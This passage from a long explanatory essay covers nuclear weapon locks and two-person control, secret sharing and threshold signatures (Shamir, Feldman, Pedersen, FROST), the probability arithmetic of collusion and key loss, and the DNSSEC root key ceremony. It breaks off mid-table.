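In Bellovin's account, the generals came to accept the locks because they could then move short-range nuclear weapons close to the front line with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Elliott notes the irony that a control measure encouraged wider deployment. Sagan expected this kind of risk-taking from organizations that feel safer.

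During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the American missiles in Turkey had no PALs, so Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs of Staff order the local American commander to destroy them if anyone tried to launch them without presidential permission. In March 1963 the government gave the PAL project the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). The work still took much longer than Wiesner had estimated, and more than a decade after the crisis some weapons in the region were still unlocked.

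In July 1974 Greece's military rulers organized a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island. Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American nuclear weapons on their soil, were suddenly close to war. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, later wrote of an armed quarrel that year between two NATO members he did not name. During the quarrel Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, discovered that many of the American weapons there had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted the weapons. Bellovin mentions an apparent standoff over the weapons between the army and the air force of one of the two countries.

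Official records fit this story but do not confirm all of it. *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, an official Department of Defense history, says that when Turkish troops landed, Schlesinger gave an order concerning aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece, but censors have blacked out the order itself. He probably ordered nuclear weapons removed from them, since the National Security Archive reports that Kissinger told the British foreign secretary during the crisis that nuclear weapons in both countries "had been secured". The evidence that local commanders wanted the weapons is much weaker.

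The danger returned in 1975, when Turkey began closing American bases after Congress cut off military aid. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told President Ford that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", apparently meaning the weapons storage sites. To avoid an ugly incident, Schlesinger planned to tell the Turkish government that there had been some mistake, and then get the weapons out. A PAL could give American officials time to remove the weapons, but they evidently did not want to rely on one while a hostile army controlled the base.

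Workers finished installing locks about two years after the Cyprus crisis. The technology existed and the cost was small by military standards, but in 1981, almost twenty years after the president ordered the program, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, the oldest and weakest kind.

### The eight zeros

The best-known story about PALs is about a lock outside the weapon, a panel in the underground launch centers for Minuteman missiles. The United States began to deploy these missiles in 1962.

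In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that in the early 1970s his own crew followed a checklist that required them to check that the panel showed only zeros. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the code to 00000000 because it feared that a real code would delay a wartime launch. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally seen to the installation of effective locks. When Blair told him about the zeros, he said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged."

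The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Pentagon whether the story was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), which relied on reporting by *Foreign Policy*, quoted the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the June 1973 edition, the panel's eight code switches would be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". To unlock the missiles, a crew member only had to turn another switch to "enable", and the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. Blair said he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the switches also stayed at zero during the firing procedure. By March 1978, the manual required the crew to enter an unlock code before turning the switch.

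According to Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, the change arose from a plan to save money by employing fewer crews. The command proposed to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. This relaxed the two-person rule, so the command needed a technical substitute. It removed the enabling code from the launch center and installed a panel that required a code sent with the launch order. Blair added that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the rule.

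The Air Force's denial may be literally correct. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the equipment that unlocked the missiles, so the zeros may have been the setting that released a stored code, not the code itself. But the crews would still have had everything they needed to unlock their missiles, which is Blair's main point. The command's own history supports him, since it lists ending the launch center's "independent launch capability" as one purpose of the new equipment. His evidence is strongest for the 1970s, when he served, and weaker for the 1960s.

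Blair also accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, Nextgov reported. If he meant NSAM 160, that goes somewhat too far, because the order covered only weapons sent to NATO commands. The Air Force seems to have frustrated McNamara's intentions without disobeying Kennedy's order. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for these missiles, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

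Without an outside code, the main barrier to an unauthorized launch was the number of officers who had to cooperate. Senior commanders could also pose a risk. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, and worried that Power was unstable and could launch the force under certain conditions. A code held outside the command would have restrained Power as well as his crews, which may help explain why the command did not want one.

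### Britain's decision to do without

Britain never fitted coded locks to its free-fall nuclear bombs, which it retired in 1998. The BBC program *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that crews armed the bombs with a cylindrical key like the ones used for bicycle locks. Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, had pressed for PALs in the 1960s. The Royal Navy objected that it was insulting to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. American commanders had resented the same suggestion, but Congress and the president overruled them.

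British missile submarines can also launch without a code from outside, although several members of the crew have to cooperate. The usual justification is that an enemy might destroy London and the country's communications before anyone could send a code. Each prime minister writes a sealed letter telling submarine commanders what to do if that happens. If the letter ordered them to retaliate, they could not do so if they needed a code from a destroyed headquarters.

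This argument is better than the appeal to officers' honor, but it is not conclusive. American submarines face similar difficulties, and one radio system for reaching them under water carries only about one bit a minute. The United States nevertheless added coded controls to its submarine missiles by 1997, according to Bellovin. Britain has more to lose from a missing code, because it often has only one armed submarine on patrol. It has therefore accepted a greater risk that a crew would misuse its missiles in return for more confidence that the crew could retaliate. No British crew is known to have attempted an unauthorized launch, but a few decades of good conduct cannot show what a crew would do if it believed its country had been destroyed.

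The Soviet Union also declined PALs when the United States offered the technology in 1971, preferring to have people watch other people.

### Trusting whoever holds the code

Unlike the two-person rule, a good PAL works even if everyone guarding the weapon is disloyal, but the owner must trust whoever holds the code. A corrupt codeholder still needs access to a weapon or to people who have one, but may not need an accomplice, because a loyal crew could obey a convincing false order sent with the right code.

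Where to keep the codes is another form of the always/never dilemma. If one headquarters holds them all, a single attack or communications failure could make every weapon useless, but spreading them across many bases gives more people a chance to steal or leak one. According to Bellovin, air bases keep PAL codes in encrypted form, and launch orders could carry the key that decrypts them. This lets the codes survive the loss of a headquarters without giving every base the immediate power to unlock its weapons, but the decryption key then needs the same protection.

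How an organization makes the codes is equally important. The U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* says that the NSA and Strategic Command supply the codes needed to enable and launch Minuteman missiles. One officer says in the article that the weapon system has "no single points of failure". That may be true of the equipment in the field, but a mistake or a dishonest employee where the codes are made could affect many missiles at once, and the crews would have no obvious way to notice.

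People can also be careless with codes after they receive them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three members of a missile crew in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. The Air Force reprimanded them and disciplined six other officers. Presidents have also lost control of the codes that identify them to the military. Jimmy Carter's codes were once sent to the cleaners, and FBI agents accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after he was shot.

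Splitting a code between two officers reduces the danger from either of them, but it does not protect against the person who generated the code if that person kept a copy.

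## How a secret is split so that several people must combine to use it

The simplest way to divide a code among several people is to give each person a piece of it, as the designers of some early PALs did with four-digit codes. If a piece is short, the other holders can easily guess it. For example, when four people each hold a quarter of a 128-bit cryptographic key, three of them can find the missing quarter by testing about 4 billion possibilities, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes at most. Longer pieces can be too hard to guess, but then losing one makes the whole code useless.

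Shamir's 1979 method avoids both problems. Blakley independently published another method the same year, in *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys*. In Blakley's method, the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions) through that point.

### Shamir's scheme

Two points determine a straight line, but a parabola takes three, because any number of parabolas pass through the same two points. To require three people to recover a secret, the person creating the shares, called the dealer, draws a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one other point on the curve. For a threshold of k people, the dealer uses a curve whose formula has k − 1 as its highest power.

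With ordinary numbers, the points would give hints about the secret, so Shamir used arithmetic modulo a prime. To calculate modulo 17, one divides every result by 17 and keeps the remainder, which is between 0 and 16. Thus 19 becomes 2, written 19 ≡ 2, and −1 becomes 16. The modulus has to be prime so that one can divide by any number except 0. For example, 2 × 9 = 18 ≡ 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9.

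Suppose the secret is 5 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The dealer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and uses the formula f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x².

| Holder (x) | f(x) | Remainder modulo 17 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | (1, 10) |
| 2 | 19 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| 3 | 32 | 15 | (3, 15) |
| 4 | 49 | 15 | (4, 15) |
| 5 | 70 | 2 | (5, 2) |

Holders 3 and 4 have the same number but different shares, because a share includes the holder's position on the curve.

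To recover the secret, each holder present multiplies their number by a weight that depends only on who else is there. If holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, the weight for holder 1 is (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3. The same rule gives −3 for holder 2 and 1 for holder 3. They add up the results:

3·10 − 3·2 + 1·15 = 39 ≡ 5

Any other three holders would use different weights and also get 5.

If only holders 1 and 2 conspire, they can work out 3·10 − 3·2 = 24 ≡ 7, so they know the secret is 7 plus holder 3's number. But that number could be anything from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different secret. If it is 15, the secret is 5. If it is 16, the secret is 6 and the curve is 6 + 10x + 11x², which also passes through both of their points. The dealer chose the coefficients at random, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. A faster computer would not help the conspirators, because every possible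 secret fits the two shares they hold.

Real systems use much larger primes, but the method is the same. Shamir showed that if n is 2k − 1, as with three of five, the holders can lose k − 1 shares and still recover the secret, while a thief who copies all but one of the remaining shares cannot. The dealer can add a new holder without changing anyone else's share, or issue everyone new shares of the same secret. Shamir also suggested giving important people more shares. In his example, signing a company check takes three shares. A vice-president has two and needs one colleague, while the president has three and can sign alone. An organization that did the same would let one person authorize an action alone, as the United States does with nuclear weapons.

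### Catching a dishonest dealer

The scheme works only if the dealer hands out correct shares. In the example, a dishonest dealer could give holder 3 the number 16 instead of 15. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would then recover 6, while holders 1, 2 and 4 would recover 5, and nobody would notice the error until the two groups compared results. A dishonest holder can also mislead the others. If holder 3 adds 1 to a correct share before reporting it, the others will conclude that the secret is 6, but holder 3 will know that it is 5.

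Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, noted that if the dealer authenticated each share, holders could not make up false ones, but the dealer could still authenticate bad shares. Feldman's solution was verifiable secret sharing, which lets each holder check that a share is consistent with the rest without seeing the other shares.

The version now in common use relies on the discrete logarithm problem. It is easy to raise a number to a power modulo a large prime, but with suitable numbers, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the power from the result.

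The example above can show how the check works. Powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so their exponents follow the same arithmetic modulo 17 as the shares. The dealer publishes a disguised version of each number in the formula 5 + 3x + 2x²:

8⁵ ≡ 14, 8³ ≡ 100, 8² ≡ 64 (modulo 103)

Holder 3, whose share is 15, calculates 8¹⁵ ≡ 66 and then combines the published numbers to get 14 × 100³ × 64⁹ ≡ 66. The exponents are the holder's position, 3, and its square, 9. The results match, so the share lies on the dealer's curve. The false share of 16 would have given 13. Anyone could reverse the disguise in this example by trying all 17 powers, but real systems use numbers more than 70 digits long.

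Holders can do all this without talking to the dealer or one another. Feldman thought this could let a dealer share a secret among an entire nation.

The published numbers weaken the secrecy of Shamir's scheme, because anyone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could work out the secret from the first of them. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, mixed a second random number into each published number, so that they reveal nothing about the secret, however much computing power an attacker has. (This is the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, not the historian of two-person control.) The drawbacks are that each share is twice as long as the secret, and that a dealer who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could hand out inconsistent shares undetected.

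Pedersen also proved that no scheme of this kind can avoid both dangers. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not produce inconsistent shares, then any share that passed a holder's check would lead to the same secret. A group one share short of the threshold could therefore try possible values for the missing share until one passed, and combine it with their own shares to recover the secret. They would eventually succeed, though the search might take impractically long.

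Pedersen's version seems the better choice for a secret that must last. To cheat in it, a dealer has to solve the problem before sending the last share, whereas an attacker can save Feldman's published numbers and wait decades for a better method. The advantage disappears if the secret is the private half of a signing key, because the owner has to publish the public half anyway, and that is the first number published in the common version of Feldman's scheme.

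### Creating a key that nobody has seen

Verifiable sharing does not stop a dealer from keeping a copy of the secret. Distributed key generation solves this by removing the dealer. It works because when a holder adds their shares of two secrets, the result is a share of the secrets' sum. In Pedersen's version, every participant picks a random number and shares it verifiably among the whole group. Each participant then adds up the shares they have received, and the total is their share of a key that nobody has chosen or seen. Participants sign the shares they send, so anyone who receives a bad one can publish it to prove who sent it.

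Pedersen showed that the key is completely random as long as one participant chooses at random and fewer than k of the others conspire. Many systems adopted a related protocol, which he had also suggested, but it turned out to be weaker. *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk, 2007) showed that an attacker who controls a few participants can bias the key. In outline, the attacker waits to see what the public key will be, then gets one of the corrupt participants disqualified if leaving out that participant's contribution would give a key the attacker prefers. Gennaro and colleagues designed a protocol that doesn't have this flaw but needs more communication. They also proved that the older one is safe enough for some uses, including the type of signature described below.

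According to Katz's *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation*, most proposed protocols let a single corrupt participant bias the key or prevent the group from creating one. Katz proved that a protocol needs more than one round of messages to rule out bias, and noted that full security requires most participants to be honest. An organization should therefore expect to repeat the process if someone disrupts it, and would be wise to decide beforehand who may exclude the disrupter.

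### Signing without putting the key together

Even a well-made key becomes vulnerable when its holders combine their shares to use it. In Shamir's example of the company checks, a machine reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key, signs the check, and destroys the key. Shamir wrote that nobody needs to guard the machine against inspection, because it contains no secrets between uses. But someone who tampered with the machine could make it save the key the next time three executives used it, and then sign checks alone.

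A threshold signature avoids this because the holders sign jointly without ever assembling the key. The method is easiest to see with Schnorr signatures, a widely used type. The signer has a private key s and publishes a public key, which is a fixed number g raised to the power s. To sign a message, the signer does the following:

1. picks a random number r, to be used only once, and calculates R = gʳ;
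2. runs R, the public key and the message through a hash function, which scrambles them into a single number c, called the challenge;
3. calculates z = r + c·s and releases R and z as the signature.

Anyone can use the public key to check that R and z fit together, but the random r hides the private key.

The calculation of z uses only addition and multiplication by a known number, so several people can each do part of it. Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 from the earlier example pick the random numbers 6, 11 and 2, and the challenge is 2. Each adds their random number to the challenge times their weight times their share:

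- Holder 1: 6 + 2 × 3 × 10 = 66 ≡ 15
- Holder 2: 11 + 2 × (−3) × 2 = −1 ≡ 16
- Holder 3: 2 + 2 × 1 × 15 = 32 ≡ 15

The three results add up to 46 ≡ 12. A single signer with the whole key would have got the same answer, since the random numbers add up to 19 ≡ 2, and 2 + 2 × 5 = 12. Yet no one ever calculated the secret, 5.

FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, turns this idea into a practical protocol. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) set out the details in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. The protocol has two rounds of messages, usually passed through a coordinator who holds no secrets.

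1. In the first round, each signer generates two secret random numbers and sends the coordinator a commitment to each one, which is g raised to that number.
2. The coordinator starts the second round by sending every signer the message and the full list of commitments. The signers check that their own commitments are on the list.
3. Each signer hashes the public key, the message, the list and their own identifier to get a "binding factor". The signer multiplies one of the two random numbers by this factor and adds the other. The result serves as the signer's single random number in the calculation above.
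4. Each signer works out the challenge, calculates their part of the signature, sends it to the coordinator, and deletes the random numbers.
5. The coordinator adds the parts together and checks the finished signature against the group's public key.

The binding factor ties each signer's contribution to one message and one list of commitments. Without it, a dishonest signer who took part in many signings at once could combine the honest signers' answers into a signature on a message they never agreed to sign. Deleting the random numbers is just as important, because if a signer reused them, an attacker could compare the answers and solve for that signer's share.

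An attacker who controls the coordinator and k − 1 holders still cannot forge a signature. Disrupting the signing is much easier, because any one of the chosen signers can spoil an attempt by sending a wrong part of the signature or none. The coordinator can check each part separately to see who sent a wrong one, then try again with a different group. A later protocol called ROAST adds protection against such disruption.

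A finished FROST signature looks like one made by a single person, so existing software can check it, but the signature does not reveal who signed. If three of five officials approved a disastrous order, an investigator would need separate records to find out which three.

RFC 9591 is the consensus of a research group and is not an official internet standard. It leaves users to decide how to create the key. An appendix describes one method, in which a trusted dealer must choose the key randomly, keep it confidential, and delete it after sending out the shares. An organization that used this method would never assemble its key to sign, but the dealer would have had the whole key at the start.

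### Guarantees that depend on hard problems

Cryptographers call a guarantee information-theoretic if it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. A computational guarantee holds only as long as nobody can solve some mathematical problem quickly enough.

| Method | Information-theoretic guarantee | Computational guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme | Fewer than k holders learn nothing | None |
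| Feldman's verifiable sharing | The shares are consistent | Fewer than k holders cannot find the secret |
| Pedersen's verifiable sharing | Fewer than k holders learn nothing | The shares are consistent |
| FROST | None against forgery | Fewer than k holders cannot forge a signature |

Shamir's guarantee is as strong as a guarantee of secrecy can be, but it covers only the shares. It works well for the combination of a safe, which appears nowhere else. A signing key, however, has a public half that anyone can see. Someone who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could calculate the private key from the public one without bribing or robbing any keyholder. The shares can also be exposed when the dealer delivers them. Connolly and colleagues suggest an encrypted internet connection, but an eavesdropper could record the traffic and break the encryption later. Delivering the shares by hand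 on paper avoids that risk, though a courier may be easier to bribe.

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, which would make FROST unsafe. The main American standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers is ML-DSA, which is based on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. These signatures are much harder to produce jointly than FROST's. A signer using ML-DSA creates a candidate signature and must discard it if it would reveal something about the private key. The test uses the private key, so the members of a group must run it together without revealing their shares, often several times before a candidate passes.

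*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) reported in January that for thresholds from 9 to 32, no earlier scheme offered standard-size signatures, a practical success rate and compatibility with the ML-DSA standard all at once. In *TALUS* (2026), which followed in March, the signers do much of the work before the message arrives, testing random numbers and keeping the usable ones. At one common security level about 32 percent pass, so the group needs roughly three tries for each signature. The method leaves some trace of a secret value in the finished signatures, and the paper calculates how much.

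NIST, the US standards agency, has not yet standardized any of these methods. It lists its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft from August 2022. In January 2026 it issued a call for threshold schemes for signatures, encryption, key generation and other tasks. Brandao (2026) announced in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* that teams would first present previews and then submit full packages in October.

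That timetable has slipped. By mid-October teams had presented 60 previews in three rounds, but NIST had still not confirmed the deadlines for full packages, which must include a specification, open-source code and test results. The previews include FROST and several schemes for ML-DSA, among them TALUS, Mithril and Quorus. The TALUS and Mithril teams said patents or pending patents might cover their work. Other teams are working on threshold versions of other quantum-resistant signatures, some of which do not use lattices, and this variety would be useful if someone found a weakness in lattice cryptography.

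*NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandao and Peralta, 2026) says that a period of public analysis will follow the full packages, and then a report that may recommend further steps, so the packages will not lead directly to a standard. An organization that needs a threshold signature today can use FROST but should plan to replace it.

### What the mathematics cannot check

All these schemes identify each keyholder by a number. FROST requires the numbers to be different, but it cannot verify that they belong to different people. One person could collect three shares under three names. Connolly and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen suitable signers by other means.

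A threshold signature scheme also cannot detect whether a keyholder consents, because a share used at gunpoint produces a valid signature. The same is true of physical keys. The Belfast bank officials opened the vault while their families were held hostage, and their keys worked as usual.

Signers may not know what they are signing. The software treats a message as a string of bytes, often just a hash that no person could read. Connolly and colleagues therefore recommend that applications check messages before they are signed, so that signers do not become "signing oracles" who approve whatever they receive. For a digital currency, they suggest checking that a transaction is correctly formed and, in some cases, that the people with a stake in it allowed and intended it. A computer can easily check a transaction's form, but somebody has to ask people whether they intended it. Thieves have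 stolen cryptocurrency by showing signers a harmless transaction while their devices signed a different one.

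## How many keyholders: the arithmetic of collusion, loss and shared failure

Whoever sets a threshold has to allow for some keyholders being corrupt and others losing their shares. They can estimate how often a k-of-n arrangement will fail from guesses at how likely corruption and loss are.

### Collusion and loss

Suppose each of n keyholders has the same chance, p, of being corrupt, and that their corruption is independent, meaning that one person's dishonesty makes nobody else's more likely. Corrupt keyholders can misuse the power if there are at least k of them. The chance of this is

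P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

If seven keyholders each have a 5% chance of being corrupt and the threshold is three, the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.36%, where 35 is the number of ways to choose three people from seven. Including the cases where four or more are corrupt brings the total to 0.38%. With a threshold of five, the chance that enough keyholders are corrupt to meet it is only about 6 in a million.

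The same formula works for loss. Lock-out happens when fewer than k shares remain, which takes n − k + 1 losses. If each keyholder also has a 5% chance of losing a share, the results for seven keyholders are:

| Threshold | Chance of misuse | Chance of lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | less than 1 in a billion |
| 2 of 7 | 4.4% | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 6 in a million |
| 4 of 7 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
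| 5 of 7 | 6 in a million | 0.38% |
| 6 of 7 | 1 in 10 million | 4.4% |
| 7 of 7 | less than 1 in a billion | 30% |

The two columns mirror each other because both risks are 5% per person. Raising the threshold from four to five adds 19 lock-outs for every misuse it prevents, so it is worthwhile only if misuse would be more than 19 times as harmful as lock-out. For going from five to six, the ratio is about 6,900. Even the move to six might be worthwhile for a power that could kill millions of people if misused and whose loss would be merely inconvenient, but it would be unacceptable for a nuclear force that needs to be able to retaliate.

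The lock-out figures are somewhat too low because they leave out corrupt keyholders who refuse to cooperate. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of losing a share and a separate 5% chance of withholding it, the risk of lock-out under a five-of-seven rule rises from 0.38% to 2.4%.

Nobody knows the value of p, and the lowest estimates of misuse are the most sensitive to it. If p is 10% instead of 5%, the chance of misuse is about 7 times as high with a threshold of three and about 29 times as high with a threshold of five. A rate of 5% is close to the share of screened personnel that American nuclear forces once removed each year, so it is not an absurd guess for general unreliability. But presumably few of the people removed for drinking or poor health would have joined a plot.

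### The cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research required the keys of all three trustees to decrypt the result of its 2025 election. Members voted for about a month to fill seven posts, according to heise online's *WTF*, but in November 2025 the association had to void the election because one trustee had lost his key. He resigned, and the association replaced him and lowered the threshold to two of three for the repeat election, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025).

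If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a key, requiring all three keys gave a 14% chance of lock-out, and requiring only two reduces it to 0.7%. If each trustee also had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the change raises the risk of collusion from 0.0125% to 0.7%. The association probably chose well, since two corrupt cryptographers seem much less likely than one who loses a key. Requiring three of five keys would have lowered both risks to about 0.12%, compared with 0.7% for two of three, but would have required two more volunteers.

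The lock-out was easy to repair because the members could vote again, but an organization that locked itself out of a key it could not replace would not have that option.

### One cause that corrupts everyone

All these figures hold only if keyholders act independently, and real keyholders rarely do. They may share an employer who can give them the same instruction, or an ideology that leads them to the same conclusion. They may use devices from the same supplier or trust the same adviser. Criminals may threaten all their families at once.

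Let c be the chance that a single cause corrupts everyone. The chance of misuse is then

c + (1 − c) × P,

where P is the figure from the first formula. If c is 1%, a three-of-seven rule has a 1.4% chance of misuse instead of 0.38%. For a five-of-seven rule, the chance goes from 6 in a million to slightly more than 1%, which is about 1,700 times as high. No threshold can bring the total below 1%, because the shared cause corrupts all seven people.

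Adding keyholders barely helps either. If they are independent, requiring seven of thirteen keyholders instead of four of seven cuts the chance of misuse from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in a million. With the shared cause included, the chance falls only from 1.02% to 1.00%.

Loss works in the same way. If everyone keeps a share in the same bank, one fire can destroy them all.

### The internet's root key

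The designers of the internet's root key, which computers use to check that answers from the internet's address book are genuine, seem to have worked from similar figures. In *My View Of The DNSSEC Root Key Signing Ceremony*, Kolkman (2015) quotes Ólafur Guðmundsson as saying that the specification formally assumes a 5% dishonesty rate. On that assumption, dividing the roles is supposed to keep the chance of a successful conspiracy below one in a million.

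This evidence is second-hand. Lamb, a member of the design team, was more casual about the target. His notes on internal collusion in *DNSSEC Root Signing HowTo, Lessons Learned, and Future Impact* (2010) include the line "pick a number: 1 in a million?" IANA, the body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, gives neither the dishonesty rate nor the target in its current rules, the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). In 2019 it removed the policy's reference to an April 2010 paper by Lamb on the outside keyholders. That paper may have been the source of the numbers.

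The threshold alone would not meet the target. Activating the device that holds the key takes three of seven outside officers. If each officer has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are dishonest is 0.38%, or about 3,800 in a million.

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), the conspirators would also have to recruit an administrator and an internal witness to enter the rooms, and a separate person to open each of the two safes. If two people at a facility hold each of these four roles, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one of the pair in a given role is corrupt. The chance that all four pairs have a corrupt member, and that three officers are corrupt as well, is 0.0975⁴ × 0.00376, or about 1 in 3 million. Having two facilities roughly doubles the risk, to 1 in 1.5 million. On this rough reconstruction, the design meets its target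 if one person's corruption doesn't make another's more likely.

But the administrators and internal witnesses work for the organization that operates the key. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one cause, such as pressure from their employer, corrupts the people in all four roles. Only the outside officers could then stop them, so this possibility raises the risk at one facility to about 38 in a million. If the same cause also corrupted the officers, the risk would be at least 10,000 in a million.

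The policy reduces that last danger by drawing the officers from separate organizations with no ties to the operator. By these figures, separating them cuts the risk from 10,000 in a million to 38, and requiring a fourth officer would cut it to about 2. But a fourth officer would add very little protection if all seven worked for the operator.

The calculation also leaves out force. As Kolkman explains, the operator's staff could drill open the officers' boxes in an emergency and activate the device without them. The officers check for this by inspecting the boxes and sealed bags, so they may discover misuse only after it has happened.

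### How extra people can make things worse

In the arithmetic so far, adding people has at worst made no difference. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that it can also do harm, through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

Bodyguards illustrate common-mode error, the danger from traitors among the guards. They have to be armed and close to the person they protect, which allowed two of Indira Gandhi's guards to kill her in 1984. A threshold reduces this danger, since one new keyholder cannot act alone, but only if it rises with the number of keyholders. With p still at 5%, going from three of seven keyholders to three of fourteen raises the chance of misuse from 0.38% to 3%.

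Social shirking means people take less care when they think someone else is checking. In April 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman was not sure what he had seen but did not object. The crew of a nearby radar plane, who were supposed to keep track of friendly aircraft, did not object either.

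Keyholders can shirk in the same way. If one careful official reads every request and catches 90% of the bad ones, 10% get through. If three officials must all approve, but each relies on the others and catches only half, 12.5% get through. Three signatures would also look more convincing than one to anyone who reviewed the decision later.

Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a system seems safer. The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, and some managers took comfort from the second one after engineers found damage to the first on earlier flights. In January 1986 they launched *Challenger* on an unusually cold morning. The cold weakened both seals, and seven astronauts died. An organization could make the same mistake with a well-guarded power. If adding keyholders halves the risk of each use, but the organization then uses the power three times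 as often, the total risk goes up by half.

In his simulation, Ghaffarzadegan found support for two of Sagan's three effects. Bunn suggested other ways extra guards could do harm, such as by weakening guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. He reported that, according to interviews and other sources, these effects had appeared at some American nuclear power plants after regulators ordered more security following the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bunn nevertheless concluded that these arguments, including his own, prove only that organizations should think carefully about how many guards to use. He seems right, because extra people could still bring a substantial benefit even if some of them slacked off.

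### Keyholders who distrust one another

Sagan's argument is much weaker if the new keyholders differ from the old ones and have reasons to watch them. In the earlier five-of-seven example, there was a 1% chance that one employer would corrupt everybody. If the keyholders instead have seven unrelated employers, each with its own 1% chance of corrupting its employee, the chance of misuse falls from 1% to about 14 in a million. The keyholders are no more honest than before and each is under just as much pressure, but the pressures are now independent of one another.

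To get this benefit, the organization has to look for every connection between keyholders that could matter. No single employer, government or family should control k keyholders, who could act alone, or n − k + 1, who could block everyone else. A group of three can do neither under a four-of-seven rule, but it could misuse the power under three-of-seven or cause a lock-out under five-of-seven. Shared software is a connection that is easy to miss. Seven rivals from seven countries could still be deceived together if they all relied on the same software to show them what they were approving.

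Suspicion helps because corrupt keyholders also have to find one another. The first formula counts any three corrupt keyholders as a conspiracy, even if none of them knows about the others. Suppose a plotter needs two accomplices, and each person he approaches has a 5% chance of agreeing, a 50% chance of reporting him and a 45% chance of quietly declining. His chance of recruiting one accomplice before anyone reports him is at most 5 in 55, or 1 in 11. For two accomplices it is at most 1 in 121, and for four it is less than 1 in 14,000. If nobody would report him, he could safely ask everyone. Keyholders therefore need somebody outside the plotter's control to report to, and must believe that reporting will not ruin them.

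Rivals are also more likely to refuse a legitimate request, out of spite or to extract a concession. If each of seven keyholders independently has a 20% chance of refusing, a five-of-seven rule fails 15% of the time and a four-of-seven rule about 3%. An organization that chooses keyholders who distrust one another can usually be safe with a lower threshold than one that chooses friends, and will probably need one.

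## Key ceremonies: the internet's root key as a working example

The internet's root key is one of the few powers under threshold custody that the operator publishes video of people using. When someone types a web address, their computer asks the domain name system (DNS) where to find the site. An attacker who supplies a false answer can send that person to an impostor site. DNS operators therefore sign their answers, and resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, check the signatures through a chain that begins with the root key signing key (KSK). The KSK signs only a second set of keys. The American company Verisign uses those keys to sign the root zone, the directory at the top of the system, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

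Someone who stole the KSK could sign a false second key and then forge the answer for any name, wherever they could also intercept a victim's traffic. Many websites also prove their identity with separate certificates, which would stop some of these attacks. If ICANN, the nonprofit that runs the system, lost the KSK, the loss wouldn't let anyone forge answers. But resolvers would eventually start rejecting genuine answers, and wouldn't stop until their operators installed a new key.

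### Who holds what

ICANN keeps the KSK at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. At each site the key stays inside hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store a key and use it without releasing it. Two groups of outside volunteers share control, under the terms of ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025):

| | Crypto officers | Recovery keyholders |
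|---|---|---|
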